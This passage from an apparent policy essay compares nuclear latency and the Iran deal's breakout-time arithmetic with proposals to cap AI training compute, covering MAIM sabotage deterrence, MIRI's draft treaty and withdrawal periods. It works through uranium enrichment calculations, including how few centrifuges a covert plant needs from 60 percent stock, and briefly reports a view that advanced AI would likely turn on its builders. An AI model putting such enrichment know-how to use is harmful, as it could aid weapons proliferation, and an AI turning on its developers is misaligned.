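That calculation assumes that the rival finishes its weapon. If the cheater can use its two months to destroy the rival's plants or force it to surrender, as Schelling feared, it avoids the loss of 30. In *The Abolition*, Schell called this the most important question to ask about a world without nuclear weapons. By *A Powerful Peace* (2008), he thought people greatly exaggerated the danger of a cheater bullying the whole world. But he never found an alternative to rearmament if the cheater was a great power.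 In *The Power of Abolition*, he saw no way for the United States or anyone else to stop Russia if it broke an abolition agreement, except by returning to nuclear weapons.

### Virtual arsenals and what they need

In the 1990s Michael Mazarr, an American defense analyst, proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals," a more cautious version of Schell's idea. The nuclear powers would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, but could put a few dozen back together within days or weeks. Besides the knowledge and factories that Schell relied on, they would keep warheads, guidance sets and fissile material in storage, where inspectors could count them.

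Mazarr thought the most serious difficulty might be that some states would rebuild faster than others. One of Ford's reasons to expect this is that Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads while the United States maintains old ones, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores each year. Mazarr also worried that a dictatorship might rearm faster than a democracy, where a legislature could object. Each government would have a motive to redesign its warheads for quick assembly, and the arms race would become a race to rebuild faster. An agreement to keep the speeds equal would have to cover secret weapon designs and military procedures, and Ford can hardly imagine how it would work.

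The facilities also have to survive an attack. The American physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested putting them in deep tunnels, but Ford points out that a state would need to protect a whole system. An enemy has to find a patrolling submarine to neutralize the armed missile on it. If the missile, the warhead and the submarine are stored separately, the enemy can hit the warhead depot, the assembly hall, the port or the control links, and hitting any one of these may be enough.

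Inspection shortens the time before a rival notices cheating, but it also produces an accurate list of bombing targets. Mazarr admitted that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and that it wasn't clear whether anyone could resolve the conflict.

Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar who generally thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, rejected the scheme. He argued that one state's factories can't stop another's from producing weapons, and that only finished weapons deter. He also expected each government to worry constantly that the others could rebuild faster. Mazarr replied that a race to rebuild need not end in war, because states were very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. That is reassuring only if the slower side's facilities are safe from attack, because a government that sees a chance to end the race by destroying a few depots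 may ignore its peacetime doctrine.

Ford thinks the literature has mostly overlooked another weakness. The threat to rebuild works best against a government that wants the bomb because others might get it. A government that fears its neighbor's army, or wants prestige, may not mind if its rivals rearm. It might even prefer a world in which everyone has nuclear weapons to one without them, where its neighbor's army would be decisive.

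The view has some support from practice. Ford (2009), in *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, explains how he came to take the idea seriously as the Bush administration's envoy on nonproliferation. The United States was dismantling more of its stored warheads because officials expected a modernized weapons complex to make new ones quickly if the world became more dangerous. Production capacity was replacing finished weapons as insurance, and Ford wondered how far a government could take this. The Obama administration used the same reasoning in its 2010 nuclear policy review. But both administrations kept a large deployed arsenal, so their choices are little evidence of what they would have done without one.

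Proponents can also argue that some latency is unavoidable. In 1997, analysts already credited at least three dozen countries with the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. Schell wrote that this latent capacity can never be entirely erased, and he wanted governments to keep strengthening the agreement after they had scrapped the last warhead. On this view, an agreement can determine how fast states could rebuild and who monitors them, but it can't remove their knowledge of how to build the weapons.

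### How a bomb that doesn't exist can deter

Schell and Mazarr considered how to deter rearmament after disarmament. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) what latency does for a state today, when its enemies may want to attack it for many reasons. His theory describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them to deter an attack.

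Fuhrmann calls the first "deterrence by proliferation." A country that seizes an island from a latent neighbor may win the battle easily, but the neighbor may then decide that it needs the bomb, and the winner will face a hostile nuclear power from then on. The threat works without anyone using a nuclear weapon, since the punishment is that the neighbor becomes a nuclear power.

The second is deterrence by delayed attack. The victim has no nuclear weapons today but might build some and retaliate with them in six months. This can deter only an attacker who expects the victim's plants to survive and its anger to last. Waltz described a case in which it would probably fail. An aggressor seizes a city such as Hamburg in a few days and then stops. By the time the victim has its bombs, it would have to start a nuclear war to get the city back, and the aggressor may doubt that it would.

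Fuhrmann's remaining mechanism is deterrence by doubt. An enemy may not know whether a latent state is months from a weapon, is days from one, or already has one hidden. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, told Americans that India and Pakistan could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that it made very little difference whether they had actually done so. Anyone attacking either country would have had to allow for a nuclear response. This doubt fades the further a state is from a bomb. An attacker wouldn't worry much about a hidden weapon in a country that needs three years to build one.

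The theory has three conditions. First, the state must be able to make fissile material, because a few scientists and a research reactor won't alarm anyone. Second, the issue must be important enough that others would believe the state might build a bomb over it. A government facing invasion might persuade its neighbors that it would leave the NPT, but one in a dispute over fishing rights probably would not. Third, the state must show restraint. Fuhrmann argues that latency can provoke the attacks it is supposed to deter if others believe the state is already building a weapon, because they then gain nothing by leaving it alone.

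A latent state has to convince its enemies that it would build the bomb if they attacked, but not otherwise. Japan fits this description quite well, with its declared plutonium, inspected plants and reliance on the American alliance. Whether such threats have prevented attacks is a historical question.

### Bargaining with the threat to cross

A state can also use latency to win concessions, often from an ally. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe of the Naval Postgraduate School studies how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran have bargained with superpowers by threatening to build nuclear weapons. Volpe argues that a state's bargaining power rises and then falls as it gets closer to the bomb.

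A state that uses its nuclear latency to demand concessions from a superpower has to convince it that the state will go nuclear if refused and will stop if the demand is met. The superpower won't believe the threat if the state has too little capability. It won't believe the promise if the state has too much, because a country that could finish a bomb in a few weeks might take the concessions and build one anyway. Volpe calls this the threat-assurance trade-off, and he places the most favorable point for the state at around the time it becomes able to produce fissile material.

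Suppose a superpower would lose 100 units if a certain state got the bomb. A deal's value to the superpower depends on how much the deal lowers the chance of that happening.

| The state's capability | Chance it builds a bomb if refused | Chance it builds one even if paid | Value of a deal to the superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 percent | 1 percent | 4 |
| Middling | 50 percent | 10 percent | 40 |
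| High | 80 percent | 70 percent | 10 |

The state in the last row is the most dangerous, but the superpower would pay four times as much to the state in the middle row. The superpower might prefer to spend its money on stopping the most advanced state by force.

If the state in the last row opened its plants to better inspection and shipped out its plutonium, the superpower might believe its promise again. This is one reason a latent state may welcome inspectors even though they limit what it can do.

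A state can benefit from its ability to build nuclear weapons without openly threatening to build them. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance. The Japanese foreign minister, Taro Aso, then said that his government was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons because the alliance made them unnecessary. Ford calls this "proto-deterrence", meaning that Japan got an immediate security benefit from weapons it might build later. The United States would presumably have reassured an ally after such a test anyway, but Japan's capability gave the Americans a reason to hurry.

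### Resuming a race as an answer to cheating

Applied to AI, Schell's argument is that if one party secretly trains a model far above the cap, a rival that is also at the threshold can follow. The cheater therefore gains a head start rather than a permanent monopoly. A cap that left only one state at the threshold would lack this safeguard, because nobody else could catch up in time.

The ability to resume training could also make governments more willing to sign a compute cap. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist, argued in the 1980s that a country whose industry was ready to mobilize could safely accept arms agreements with some weaknesses, because it could respond to violations. Similarly, a government that doubts whether inspectors will find every chip might accept a cap if it expects it could recover from a violation it discovers late.

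Under Plan A, countries would keep something much like Mazarr's stored components. According to Forethought, they would put some of their computing power into "cold storage", out of reach of the attacks envisaged if someone breaks the deal. The amounts would match each country's holdings before the deal, so a race that restarted from cold storage would begin with the United States ahead of China by ten to one, which China has obvious reasons to dislike.

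The active data centers would be distributed much more evenly by 2040. The United States would still have the largest share, at 35 percent, but the others together would have nearly twice as much. Before the deal, the others together have only a quarter as much as the United States.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that rough estimate, the United States would be about five times as fast as China before the deal, and about one and a half times as fast with the shares planned for 2040 and the same published methods. Plan A therefore comes much closer than the present world to Schell's requirement that rivals be able to rebuild at similar speeds. But it does so by making everyone faster, which makes a late start a greater disadvantage.

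### Spreading compute to prevent domination

Plan A would spread compute more to prevent a concentration of power than to deter. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it would be terrible if a few company heads or one president controlled armies of AI systems far more capable than anyone else's. The plan would therefore let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier. He expects this to happen more or less by itself if AI progress is slow and developers publish their research.

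Kokotajlo worries about power within countries as well as between them. He argues that no American president could use the nuclear arsenal to become dictator, because threatening to bomb the country's own cities would not help win an election. But a superintelligent system would be good at nearly everything, including domestic politics. In the scenario's 2030s, companies in several countries sell AI of about the same quality, so none can manipulate elections with AI that its competitors lack.

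This is a stronger argument for letting others catch up than anything in the nuclear literature. Few people would claim that more countries should approach the bomb so that no president can misuse it at home. The argument also changes how to count threshold states. In Schelling's account each extra one is another possible cheater, while in Kokotajlo's it is also another obstacle to a monopoly. A country with two percent of the world's compute does little to prevent a monopoly and may add a good deal to the risk of cheating, so the argument supports having a handful of strong competitors better than it supports having dozens of weak ones.

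Volpe's trade-off suggests that some of these countries would use their chips as bargaining leverage. A country with a thousand chips would get little in return for promising not to build superintelligence. One with a few million chips could seriously threaten to build it, but others would find its promise of restraint hard to believe unless they could monitor the chips. Such countries might ask for more than the data centers and share of the wealth that Plan A offers them.

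### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival can also respond to a breakout by sabotaging it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect other states to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's rivals are better off if such a project fails. A state that builds a superintelligent system and controls it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power, and its rivals' survival will depend on its goodwill. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Rivals could secretly degrade a training run, attack the data center through its computers, or bomb it. Because Hendrycks and colleagues consider such attacks fairly easy, they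 think this kind of deterrence already exists between the leading powers.

They don't assume it will remain stable without effort. A government might mistake an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance, or retaliate against a cyberattack with missiles. They therefore recommend that states tell each other in advance which steps would lead to which responses, build data centers far from cities, and let others see what goes on inside them.

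Despite the name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack and never has to act if deterrence works, whereas a state practicing MAIM threatens to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. That threat resembles preventive war, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the examples are better evidence that governments consider prevention than that they carry it out.

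MAIM also needs each state's data centers to be vulnerable so that rivals can always stop a cheater before it finishes, whereas Schell wanted each state's means of rearming to survive an attack so that a cheater would always face a response. A country that buries its chips under a mountain so that it can resume training also protects them from sabotage, and its neighbors can't know which purpose it had in mind. Plan A tries to combine the two approaches by exposing the active data centers and protecting the reserves in cold storage. This depends on keeping the reserves too small for an intelligence explosion of their own.

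A state needs hackers, agents or missiles to sabotage someone else's project, but it doesn't need to be at the threshold itself. MAIM may therefore be a reason to worry less about existing threshold states, but it gives no reason to create more. Each new one would be another project for the others to watch, and most would be too weak to sabotage a great power in return.

### A threat that also endangers the one who makes it

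When a latent nuclear state threatens to build the bomb, everyone knows roughly what it would get. The United States used two nuclear weapons in 1945, and governments have tested many more since. A state can calculate what a bomb would do to a particular city. Its bomb is also quite unlikely to go off by accident in its own depot, so most of the danger falls on the enemy.

A government that resumes a race to superintelligence can't predict what it will get or what scale of training will produce it. If the worries behind the cap are justified, the danger falls on its own population as much as on the cheater's. Kokotajlo considers this an extreme difference between nuclear weapons and AI. He thinks that, under current conditions, highly advanced AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A government that agreed with him would be accepting that risk for itself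 if it resumed training to punish a cheater, so the cheater has some reason to doubt that it would resume.

The threat of a dangerous race may also mainly frighten governments that were unlikely to cheat anyway. The governments most likely to cheat are those that think the danger is small or that they can manage it, so a warning about the danger won't do much to deter them. They may still be deterred by the prospect of losing the race, or of a rival having an equally powerful system a few weeks later. This part of Schell's argument carries over to AI, as long as the rival can catch up before the cheater's system gives it a decisive advantage.

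If AI caps failed, the result would also be less familiar than in Schell's scheme. He could reasonably say that if abolition failed, the world would return to a balance of terror it had already survived for decades. Two states with superintelligent systems might reach a similar balance, or the one that started three weeks earlier might keep increasing its lead. There is no history of such a balance to judge by.

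The threat to resume is more convincing against small violations. Suppose a country trains a model with three times the permitted compute, and the level that frightens people is a thousand times the cap. The other countries could announce that they will now train at three times the cap too. This would remove the cheater's advantage and add only modest danger, so the cheater would have little reason to doubt the threat. But repeated responses like this would move everyone towards the dangerous level. After six more rounds of tripling, the permitted compute would be more than two thousand times the original cap.

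## The view that breakout time is what matters, and that a treaty can lengthen it

Schelling and Schell disagreed about what governments would do with their ability to rearm, but both took that ability more or less as given. Arms control negotiators often try to change it. They think the number of threshold states matters less than how close each one is to a weapon. In their view, a world in which ten states each need five years to build a weapon is safer than one in which two states need a week, because five years gives others time to notice and respond.

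The best-known attempt to lengthen breakout time by agreement is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Its designers wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, and they could calculate which limits would achieve this because the physics of enrichment is well understood. Some AI planners now want to copy the approach, although nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

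### The arithmetic of enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at 50,000 or more revolutions a minute, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each machine separates the two isotopes only a little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in chains called cascades. A cascade turns its feed into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, known as tails.

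The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting this takes. For F kilograms of feed, P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails:

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in each stream, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula gives the total increase in V, a measure of how much further the isotopes have been separated.

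Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) to make one kilogram at 90 percent, leaving tails at 0.3 percent. The same amount of uranium-235 must come out as went in, so the feed is (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms, of which about 217 become tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.758 + (217 × 5.771) − (218 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU. A fairly simple implosion bomb needs 20 to 25 kilograms of this uranium, according to Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Making 25 kilograms takes about 4,800 SWU.

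Most of this work comes early, because that is when the plant removes most of the uranium-238. Of the original 218 kilograms of uranium, only 19 remain at 5 percent enrichment, about 4.6 at 20 percent, and about 1.5 at 60 percent. The last step to 90 percent removes just half a kilogram.

The table shows what this means for a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year and is used to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, again with 0.3 percent tails.

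| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of work already done | Work left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5,460 kg | none | 4,820 SWU | 11.6 months |
| 3.67 percent | 665 kg | 64 percent | 1,730 SWU | 4 months |
| 5 percent | 477 kg | 71 percent | 1,390 SWU | 3.3 months |
| 20 percent | 114 kg | 90 percent | 460 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 38 kg | 98 percent | 110 SWU | 8 days |

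Published figures for the last row differ slightly. Holdren, who assumes a final enrichment of 93 percent, calculates that 97 percent of the total work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that taking Iran's whole stock of 60 percent uranium to 90 percent would need 564 SWU, about one percent of the work already done to produce that stock. That figure is consistent with a plant that leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in the tails. Such a plant gets less bomb material from the same stock but finishes sooner, which a government in a hurry might prefer.

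The number of months needed to produce a given amount of SWU depends on how many centrifuges a state has and how good they are. Holdren rates Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year and its newest at 6 to 10. A modern commercial machine in Europe or the United States produces about 50 SWU a year. So 5,000 IR-1s would need about a year to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium, as would 100 modern commercial machines.

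No agreement can let a country with a large civilian nuclear industry make all its own reactor fuel and also keep it a year away from bomb material. Holdren estimates that fueling one big power reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, a plant with that capacity could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about twelve days.

### How the Iran deal bought a year

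When the negotiations began, Iran's breakout time was on the order of weeks, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), or two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. In return, Iran would get sanctions relief.

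The deal did this with three main limits. Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges and agreed to keep 6,104, all IR-1s, and to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of them. It also agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for power reactors, and to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from several tons of UF6 to 300 kilograms.

All three limits are needed. Without the limit on the stock, Iran could have accumulated enough 3.67 percent uranium to have 64 percent of the enrichment work for many bombs already done. The limit of 300 kilograms of UF6 allowed it about 200 kilograms of uranium, less than a third of what one bomb requires, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Without the limit on centrifuge types, 5,060 of the newest machines could have done all the enrichment for one bomb in one to two months.

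Breakout time also gave the two sides one number to bargain over instead of three unrelated ones, so they could trade one limit for another. If Iran had kept about a ton of UF6 instead of 300 kilograms, it would have had enough enriched feed for a whole bomb, and negotiators would have had to cut its working IR-1s from 5,060 to about 2,200 to preserve the one-year margin. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who called breakout time "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted.

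The one-year breakout estimate was somewhat less firm than it looked, because it depended on how many centrifuges Iran used and how fast they enriched. With the permitted stock, 5,060 centrifuges would have had to do about 3,900 SWU, which takes eleven and a half months at 0.8 SWU per machine a year and about nine months at 1 SWU. Before the deal, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that 6,500 IR-1s would need only about nine months, or seven to eight if Iran kept half a ton of enriched UF6, and asked which assumptions the administration had used. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated a year for the 5,060 machines, but ten months if Iran also used its installed machines that were not enriching. The Washington Institute later urged negotiators, in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout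 Time Does Not Shrink*, to specify Iran's total enrichment capacity, which would have accounted for any change in the machines.

Still, the analysts were arguing about whether breakout would take nine months or twelve, which is a small disagreement compared with the ones about AI.

### What the year left out

The one-year estimate, the most closely negotiated number in the deal, was based on Iran using its declared plants. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, an approach the Arms Control Association calls a "sneak-out" in *Appendix D*, its guide to breakout calculations.

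Supporters reasonably replied that a state starting from nothing at a secret site needs much longer to break out than one using everything it already has, as Defense One points out. The secret site would need thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, or hundreds of more advanced ones, and natural uranium to put in them. The deal gave the IAEA timely access to undeclared sites, and officials at the agency and in Washington said they were confident they would detect a breakout at either a declared or a secret plant.

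This reply is much weaker if the state starts with highly enriched uranium. A secret plant meant to make one bomb's worth in a year needs about 4,800 IR-1 centrifuges if it starts with natural uranium. If it starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent, it needs about 110, or fewer than twenty of Iran's newest model. A real cascade would need somewhat more, but it could still fit in a small building. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* also says that secret sites can be smaller and easier to hide when the starting material is close to weapons grade. The limits on declared material therefore also made covert breakout harder.

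Critics also pointed out that building a bomb takes more than enriched gas. Engineers have to turn the gas into metal, shape it, surround it with precisely timed explosives and fit the result to a missile. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought this work would take Iran about a year. They assumed Iran could do it while enriching, so the total was also about a year. Doing one after the other would have taken about two years.

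Later estimates of the time for building the weapon vary widely. A State Department official still gave about a year in 2022, General Mark Milley told Congress "several months" in 2023, and Holdren found respectable estimates from a month to a year. So when officials said Iran was a week from breakout, they meant it could have enough material for a bomb in a week, and building the bomb would take longer. But that work is easier to hide than a large enrichment plant, and once the material has left the plant, other governments may not know where to look for it.

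A state is also unlikely to break out for a single bomb. The Arms Control Association argues that with only one bomb, Iran would have had to stake everything on an untested weapon, and that making several would have taken longer and been easier to detect. By this reasoning the one-year figure was too pessimistic, but covert plants make it too optimistic, and there is no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

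The objection that mattered most in American politics was that the limits would expire. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington group that specializes in breakout calculations, Iran planned to expand its manufacture of centrifuges after eight years and install more of the advanced models in years eleven to thirteen. After that, Iran would apparently face no limit on two of those models. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* examined when Iran could cut its breakout time to four weeks without breaking any rule.

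The Arms Control Association replied that the deal held total enrichment capacity steady through year thirteen, limited the stockpile for fifteen years and continued some monitoring until year twenty. This answers the worry about a sudden jump in year eleven, but it addresses the worry about year sixteen only by assuming that other governments would have negotiated something else by then.

### How the year disappeared

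The limits did not last until their expiry dates. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, and the IAEA first confirmed that it had exceeded them in July 2019. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* estimated that the breakout time was 3.8 months by late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

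Iran began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 percent in April 2021. In March 2022 a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than that. By then, Holdren estimates, Iran's plants could do 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, and it had enough 60 percent uranium for 11 to 14 weapons if enriched further. After Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, American agencies estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. Aaj News' *US intelligence* (2026) reported that they hadn't changed that estimate by the following spring.

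Supporters of the deal can fairly say that breakout time shrank because the United States left. It stayed near a year while both sides complied, and then took time to shrink because Iran had to reinstall centrifuges and rebuild its stockpile. About seven months after the first confirmed violation, Iran was still nearly four months from having enough material for a bomb. The limits on equipment and material therefore gave some protection even after the agreement had failed.

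But State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the limits would have lengthened the breakout time again only to something under a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Inspectors can seal or remove machines, but Iran would keep the experience of operating them. This could be a much larger problem for AI, where progress depends heavily on methods.

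### A ceiling well below the danger

An essay published in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, proposes copying the Iranian design for a pause in AI development. Governments would first define the dangerous level. The essay suggests AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons. They would then set the ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would need two to three years to reach the dangerous level.

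The ceiling has to be that low because AI systems help build their successors. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to the dangerous level would take less time than going from 60 to 80. A model at 80 percent might be harmless itself but leave a cheater too close to the dangerous level for anyone to stop it in time.

The essay contrasts this with uranium, where having the first half of a bomb's material doesn't speed up the second half. That is true of the quantity of uranium, but the enrichment level behaves much as AI would on the essay's account. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is two thirds of the way to 90 percent by concentration, but 98 percent of the enrichment work is already done. The Iran deal is therefore a better precedent than the essay claims, because its negotiators also had to set the ceiling far below the dangerous level, for a similar reason.

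The important difference is that physicists know the shape of the enrichment curve, while nobody knows the shape of the AI one. The essay therefore builds in a margin for error by aiming for a breakout time of three years, so that if the estimate is too high by a factor of three, one year remains instead of four months. The factor of three is also a guess, but using it is better than treating a rough estimate as exact.

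By the essay's own figures, meeting the target would require undoing some existing AI progress. The essay estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the present rate, so it suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A cheater would then have to start from the best models with publicly downloadable weights, which the essay places six to eight months behind. Adding those months gives a breakout time of roughly one and a half to two and a half years at today's pace, so deletion alone might not reach even the lower target. Governments would also have to limit chips to slow the cheater down.

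The limits on models and chips can substitute for each other, much like the limits on Iran's stockpile and centrifuges. The essay suggests, as an illustration, that a pause with GPT-6 as the best permitted model and some number of chips per organization might have the same breakout time as one with the older Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. Nobody has measured how many extra chips would offset a weaker model. If an estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, inspectors could verify every chip and still not know that the margin was gone.

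The ceiling would also move. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it. If someone released the weights of a forbidden model, the authority would cut the number of chips anyone could hold. These steps follow from fixing the breakout time, but they would be hard on the members, because a company that obeyed every rule could still lose its best product after someone else published a better training method.

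### MIRI's low cap and monitored chips

The MIRI agreement relies on inspectors and enforcement to catch anyone who exceeds its cap, and doesn't set a target breakout time in months. But Scher and colleagues admit that because their plan leaves the chips in existence, a country that defied it might build superintelligence quickly, before others could stop it. If governments instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more.

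They decided against scrapping because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The Iran deal made a similar choice when it left Iran with 5,060 working centrifuges, although leaving none would have been safer. In both cases, negotiators accept a shorter breakout time to get an agreement, though the Iran negotiators could estimate how much shorter it would be.

MIRI's design partly makes up for this by controlling the starting point. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap. Countries could keep using today's models but could not train them much further. This is less drastic than deleting the weights, but it leaves them available to a state that breaks the agreement.

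An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes how inspections would work. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared buildings. Inspectors might have to be able to reach each building from an international airport within 12 hours. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

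A fixed cap on FLOP also weakens over time, even if the treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four to hold ability constant. But their agreement doesn't monitor training below 10^22 FLOP. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate, to about two chips after two years.

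This is why they want to restrict research as well. Some improvements also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. In an emergency, the draft treaty would let the head of the new inspection agency lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the governing council would have to approve the change. That is quick for an international body, but it helps only if the agency learns of the discovery.

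An AI breakout also has no stage quite like the year Iran was expected to need to build a warhead. Developers test and adjust a new model after the main training, but they can run it on the chips they already have. Training time is therefore closer to the full breakout time for AI than enrichment time is for a nuclear weapon.

### Leaving with notice

A state may also leave legally, since many arms control treaties let a member withdraw with notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. For the other members, the notice period works like extra breakout time, as long as the departing state keeps to the limits until the period ends.

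Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a compute cap. The number comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts to build a data center for them. The members want to be able to leave and resume their own development before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes twelve months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four. A member that had to give a year's notice could be overtaken while it waited.

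Four months is short for a treaty. Finke compares it with a survey of 86 international agreements, about 72 percent of which had longer notice periods. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, the original START treaty six, the Paris climate agreement a year and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

The derivation depends on a cap so high that training a model at that level requires a very large data center. At MIRI's cap, a thousand chips are enough, and a country could install them in an existing building. Finke notes that construction time could fall if the agreement restricted smaller facilities. By the same logic, the notice period would then have to be shorter too, perhaps so short that the other members would get hardly any warning.

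The MIRI draft treaty requires a state to wait twelve months before leaving. During that time, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors destroy them. A state that followed this procedure would no longer be a threshold state when it left. North Korea, which withdrew from the NPT in 2003, faced no such requirement and kept its plants.

Finke wants to protect members from an outsider, while MIRI wants to protect everyone from a member that leaves. Finke also assumes that signatories can't switch off each other's chips and that they keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Under those assumptions, a large power would have little reason to surrender its chips when it leaves. MIRI responds that a state that leaves would still be open to sabotage or military attack if it worked on superintelligence. That threat might persuade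 a small country, but if the departing state were China or the United States, enforcing the exit rule could mean a war between nuclear powers.

### Which limits add the most time

The main ways to lengthen an AI breakout have rough counterparts in the Iran deal.

| Limit | Iranian counterpart | Effect on a breakout | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | Enrichment to 3.67 percent at most | Starts from a weaker model | Train a larger model on the same chips |
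| Total number of chips | 5,060 old centrifuges | Makes forbidden training slower | Hide or make more chips |
| Location of chips | Enrichment at one inspected site | Others notice sooner and can reach the chips | Seize the building |
| Deletion of model weights | Cutting the stock to 300 kg | Forces the state to repeat earlier training | Keep a secret copy |
| Access to models in place of training | Russian fuel for Iran's reactor | Leaves the state without chips and experience | Start a program of its own |

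A cap on the size of each training run mainly gives inspectors something to check. By itself it adds little breakout time, because a state can exceed it on the day it decides to. If training time is the size of the run divided by the speed of the chips, a million H100s at half capacity could complete a run at MIRI's cap in about half an hour.

Limiting the number of chips works more directly. With half the chips, a given training run takes twice as long. New chips are also hard to make in secret, because one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them and makes only about sixty a year. The centrifuge supply chain never had such a bottleneck. However, companies had already sold millions of AI chips before anyone agreed to count them. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal dealt with the plants of a single country.

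Consolidating chips in monitored buildings lengthens the response window, because other states would see a seizure at once and know where to strike. It doesn't lengthen breakout time, because a government that sends soldiers into the building would have everything that was there the day before. Lengthening breakout time would require keeping the chips in another country or making them depend on a key that someone else holds. Finke mentions proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A state that seized its own data center would then also have to defeat the lock.

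Deleting weights is the hardest of the five to verify. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, and inspectors could weigh what remained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary disk drive. A government could watch a company erase its copies and never learn about one that an employee had taken home. Deletion would probably stop companies from using a model openly, but a treaty's drafters shouldn't count on the extra months against a state that planned to cheat.

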